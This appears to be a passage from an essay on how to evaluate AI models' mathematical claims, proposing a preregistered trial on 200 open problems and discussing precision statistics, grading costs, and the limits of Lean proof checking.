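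The choices that registration restricts can reverse a result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on the model, the prompt and other defensible choices. Vaccaro thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room for such choices because their questions and metrics are fixed. A trial on open problems restores much of that freedom because its designers have to choose the problems, the budget and the rules for what counts as solved.

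*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals don't require registration. It also reports that registration can make projects longer and more stressful, but that researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. Some reporting standards encourage registration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives full credit only to reports that state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether the evaluators registered that interpretation beforehand.

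Pre-registering a test doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023) gives the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts only whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do, but a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could pre-register the easier task and report a success that is true but misleading.

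Keeping test questions private and publishing a model's failures are both useful, but they conflict, because outsiders can't check the marking without seeing the questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that nobody can assess whether a test is valid from its total scores alone.

First Proof avoids the conflict by using new problems each time. For the June batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that kept no data. They then committed to publishing the problems, every solution, the referee reports and the systems' logs. This works well, but each batch uses up ten unpublished theorems.

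### A trial on 200 open problems

Open problems are far more plentiful, and their answers can't leak because nobody has them. An independent group could combine these proposals in one trial:

1. Experts collect 1,000 open problems with precise statements, sort them by how much attention each has received, and draw 200 at random.
2. The group registers the list, the exact model versions, the prompts, the marking rules and a budget of $300 per attempt. It also registers a forecast of each model's solve rate, based on its benchmark scores.
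3. Each model makes five separate attempts at every problem, without internet access or a proof checker. At the end of each attempt, it either presents a solution as correct or says that it has none.
4. Experts check every solution the model presents, with Lean's help where possible, and search the literature for earlier ones.
5. The group publishes all the attempts, including the failures.

To keep developers from preparing for those 200 problems, the group could keep the list secret until the trial ends and register only its cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. The model would have no proof checker to correct it and could present false solutions, so this trial could measure precision, which the Erdős trial couldn't.

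Suppose that on its first attempts a model presents solutions to 60 of the 200 problems, and all 60 are right. Its solve rate is 30%, with a 95% range of about 24% to 36% for the whole collection. Its observed precision is 100%, but its true error rate could still be well above zero. If each claim has a chance e of being wrong and the claims are independent, then

chance that n claims are all right = (1 − e)^n

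A model that was wrong once in 20 claims would get 60 out of 60 right 4.6% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Claims checked | Errors found | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | just under 1% |
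| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

If a model makes 60 claims and all are correct, the result supports an error rate below about 5%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 claims, all correct. At 60 claims per 200 problems, reaching 300 would take all 1,000 problems.

The five attempts together might also produce about 300 claims, but these would be less informative than claims on 300 different problems, because a model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again. If its answers to each problem were either all right or all wrong, 300 claims on 60 problems would be no more informative than 60 claims, one per problem. The group should therefore estimate precision from the first attempts and use the other four mainly to measure consistency. If 216 of the 240 further attempts at the 60 solved problems succeed, the consistency is 90%. This rate excludes the attempts that were used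 to select the problems, so it avoids the bias in Astra's 70% on the Erdős conjectures.

The choice of problems affects how much the trial can show. If all 200 were as hard as the Erdős conjectures, a model with a 3% solve rate would solve about six. Six correct claims with no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 39%. Including easier open problems would give more claims to check, but most of the evidence would come from the easier ones. The group should report precision separately for obscure and well-studied problems, even though the estimate for well-studied ones will be much less certain.

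An evaluation should specify beforehand what would count as failure. A rule that allows no errors in 60 claims is harsh, since a model that is wrong on only 1% of claims would fail it 45% of the time. Passing good models as well as rejecting bad ones requires more claims and a rule that tolerates an occasional error.

Comparing the registered forecasts with the results would test whether benchmark scores predict solve rates on unsolved problems. With five models, the solve rates would match the order of the benchmark scores by chance only once in 120 times. Even if the order matched, the forecasts could still be far too high or too low, as many have been.

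### Cost, delay and used-up problems

Five attempts at each of 200 problems, at $300 per attempt, would cost up to $300,000 in computing per model. Checking the results could cost more. Grading 39 solutions for First Proof took 30 experts two days, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, checking 300 claims would take 460 days of expert time. Once the claims are on record, an AI system could try to translate them into Lean, and experts would only have to check the formal statements of those that passed Lean's check. If 42% passed, the share of OpenAI's October manuscripts with Lean proofs, experts would need about 270 days, plus the time spent on the statements.

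That is expensive for a university but not for a company that spent millions on computing for a single result. Company funding raises doubts about independence, but these are manageable. First Proof, for example, accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic while running its own tests.

Delay is a more serious problem, because new models appear every few months. But researchers can do much of the work before they choose a model. First Proof spent March to May preparing its June batch, then tested and graded all four systems in less than two weeks. A larger trial would take longer to grade, and its precision figures might soon be out of date. Its findings on how well benchmark scores predict solve rates might hold for longer, though a new generation of models could change that relationship too.

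Once a problem has been solved, it can't test later models in the same way, because they may have trained on the solution. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping such problems, which leaves a harder set.

Drawing 200 new problems from the reserve of 1,000 would help. By then, other people will have solved some of the reserve problems, probably the easier ones, so the second set may still be harder than the first. The group could measure the difference by running one of the original models on both sets, if its developer still offers it.

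### When a computer can check the proof

Perhaps a model's reliability hardly matters in mathematics, because Lean can check its proofs. If Lean cheaply rejects every false proof, a model that is wrong 97 times out of 100 wastes money but doesn't mislead anyone. The useful measure is then the cost of each verified solution, and better precision or consistency matters only if it lowers that cost. For example, readers can accept GPT-6 Astra's proof of Erdős problem 126 without trusting the model, because Lean has checked every step.

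The argument is right for problems like that one, but it fails when the formal statement doesn't match the question, because Lean will then verify a correct proof of the wrong statement. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements AlphaProof Nexus proved included two of the three parts of Erdős problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138. Both problems are still open.

When the real problems are hard, a few incorrect formal statements can account for a large share of a model's verified proofs. Suppose that 10 of 200 formal statements misstate the original problem in a way that makes them easy, and a model proves half of those but only 3% of the other 190. It will have about 11 verified proofs, and five of them will not solve the original problem. Checking each proved statement against the original would catch most of these errors. If an AI model does that checking, the results again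 depend on a model's reliability.

Lean also has nothing to check when a model reports that it found no solution or that an approach is hopeless. A mathematician who drops a line of work on that advice is relying entirely on the model. Lean also can't check whether an argument is new or credits the right people. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October 2026, recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. It holds all of a paper's authors responsible for the paper's claims unless the paper clearly divides their roles, and adds that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility".

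Some mathematics is still hard to state in the proof checker Lean because its library lacks the definitions, and most other fields have no comparable checker. Software has automatic tests, but incomplete work can pass them. Someone who asks a model to interpret an experiment or assess a legal argument usually has only their own judgement to check the answer. A good record on mathematical proofs would be weak evidence that the model is reliable on those tasks, so experts would have to run a similar trial on the same kind of work.
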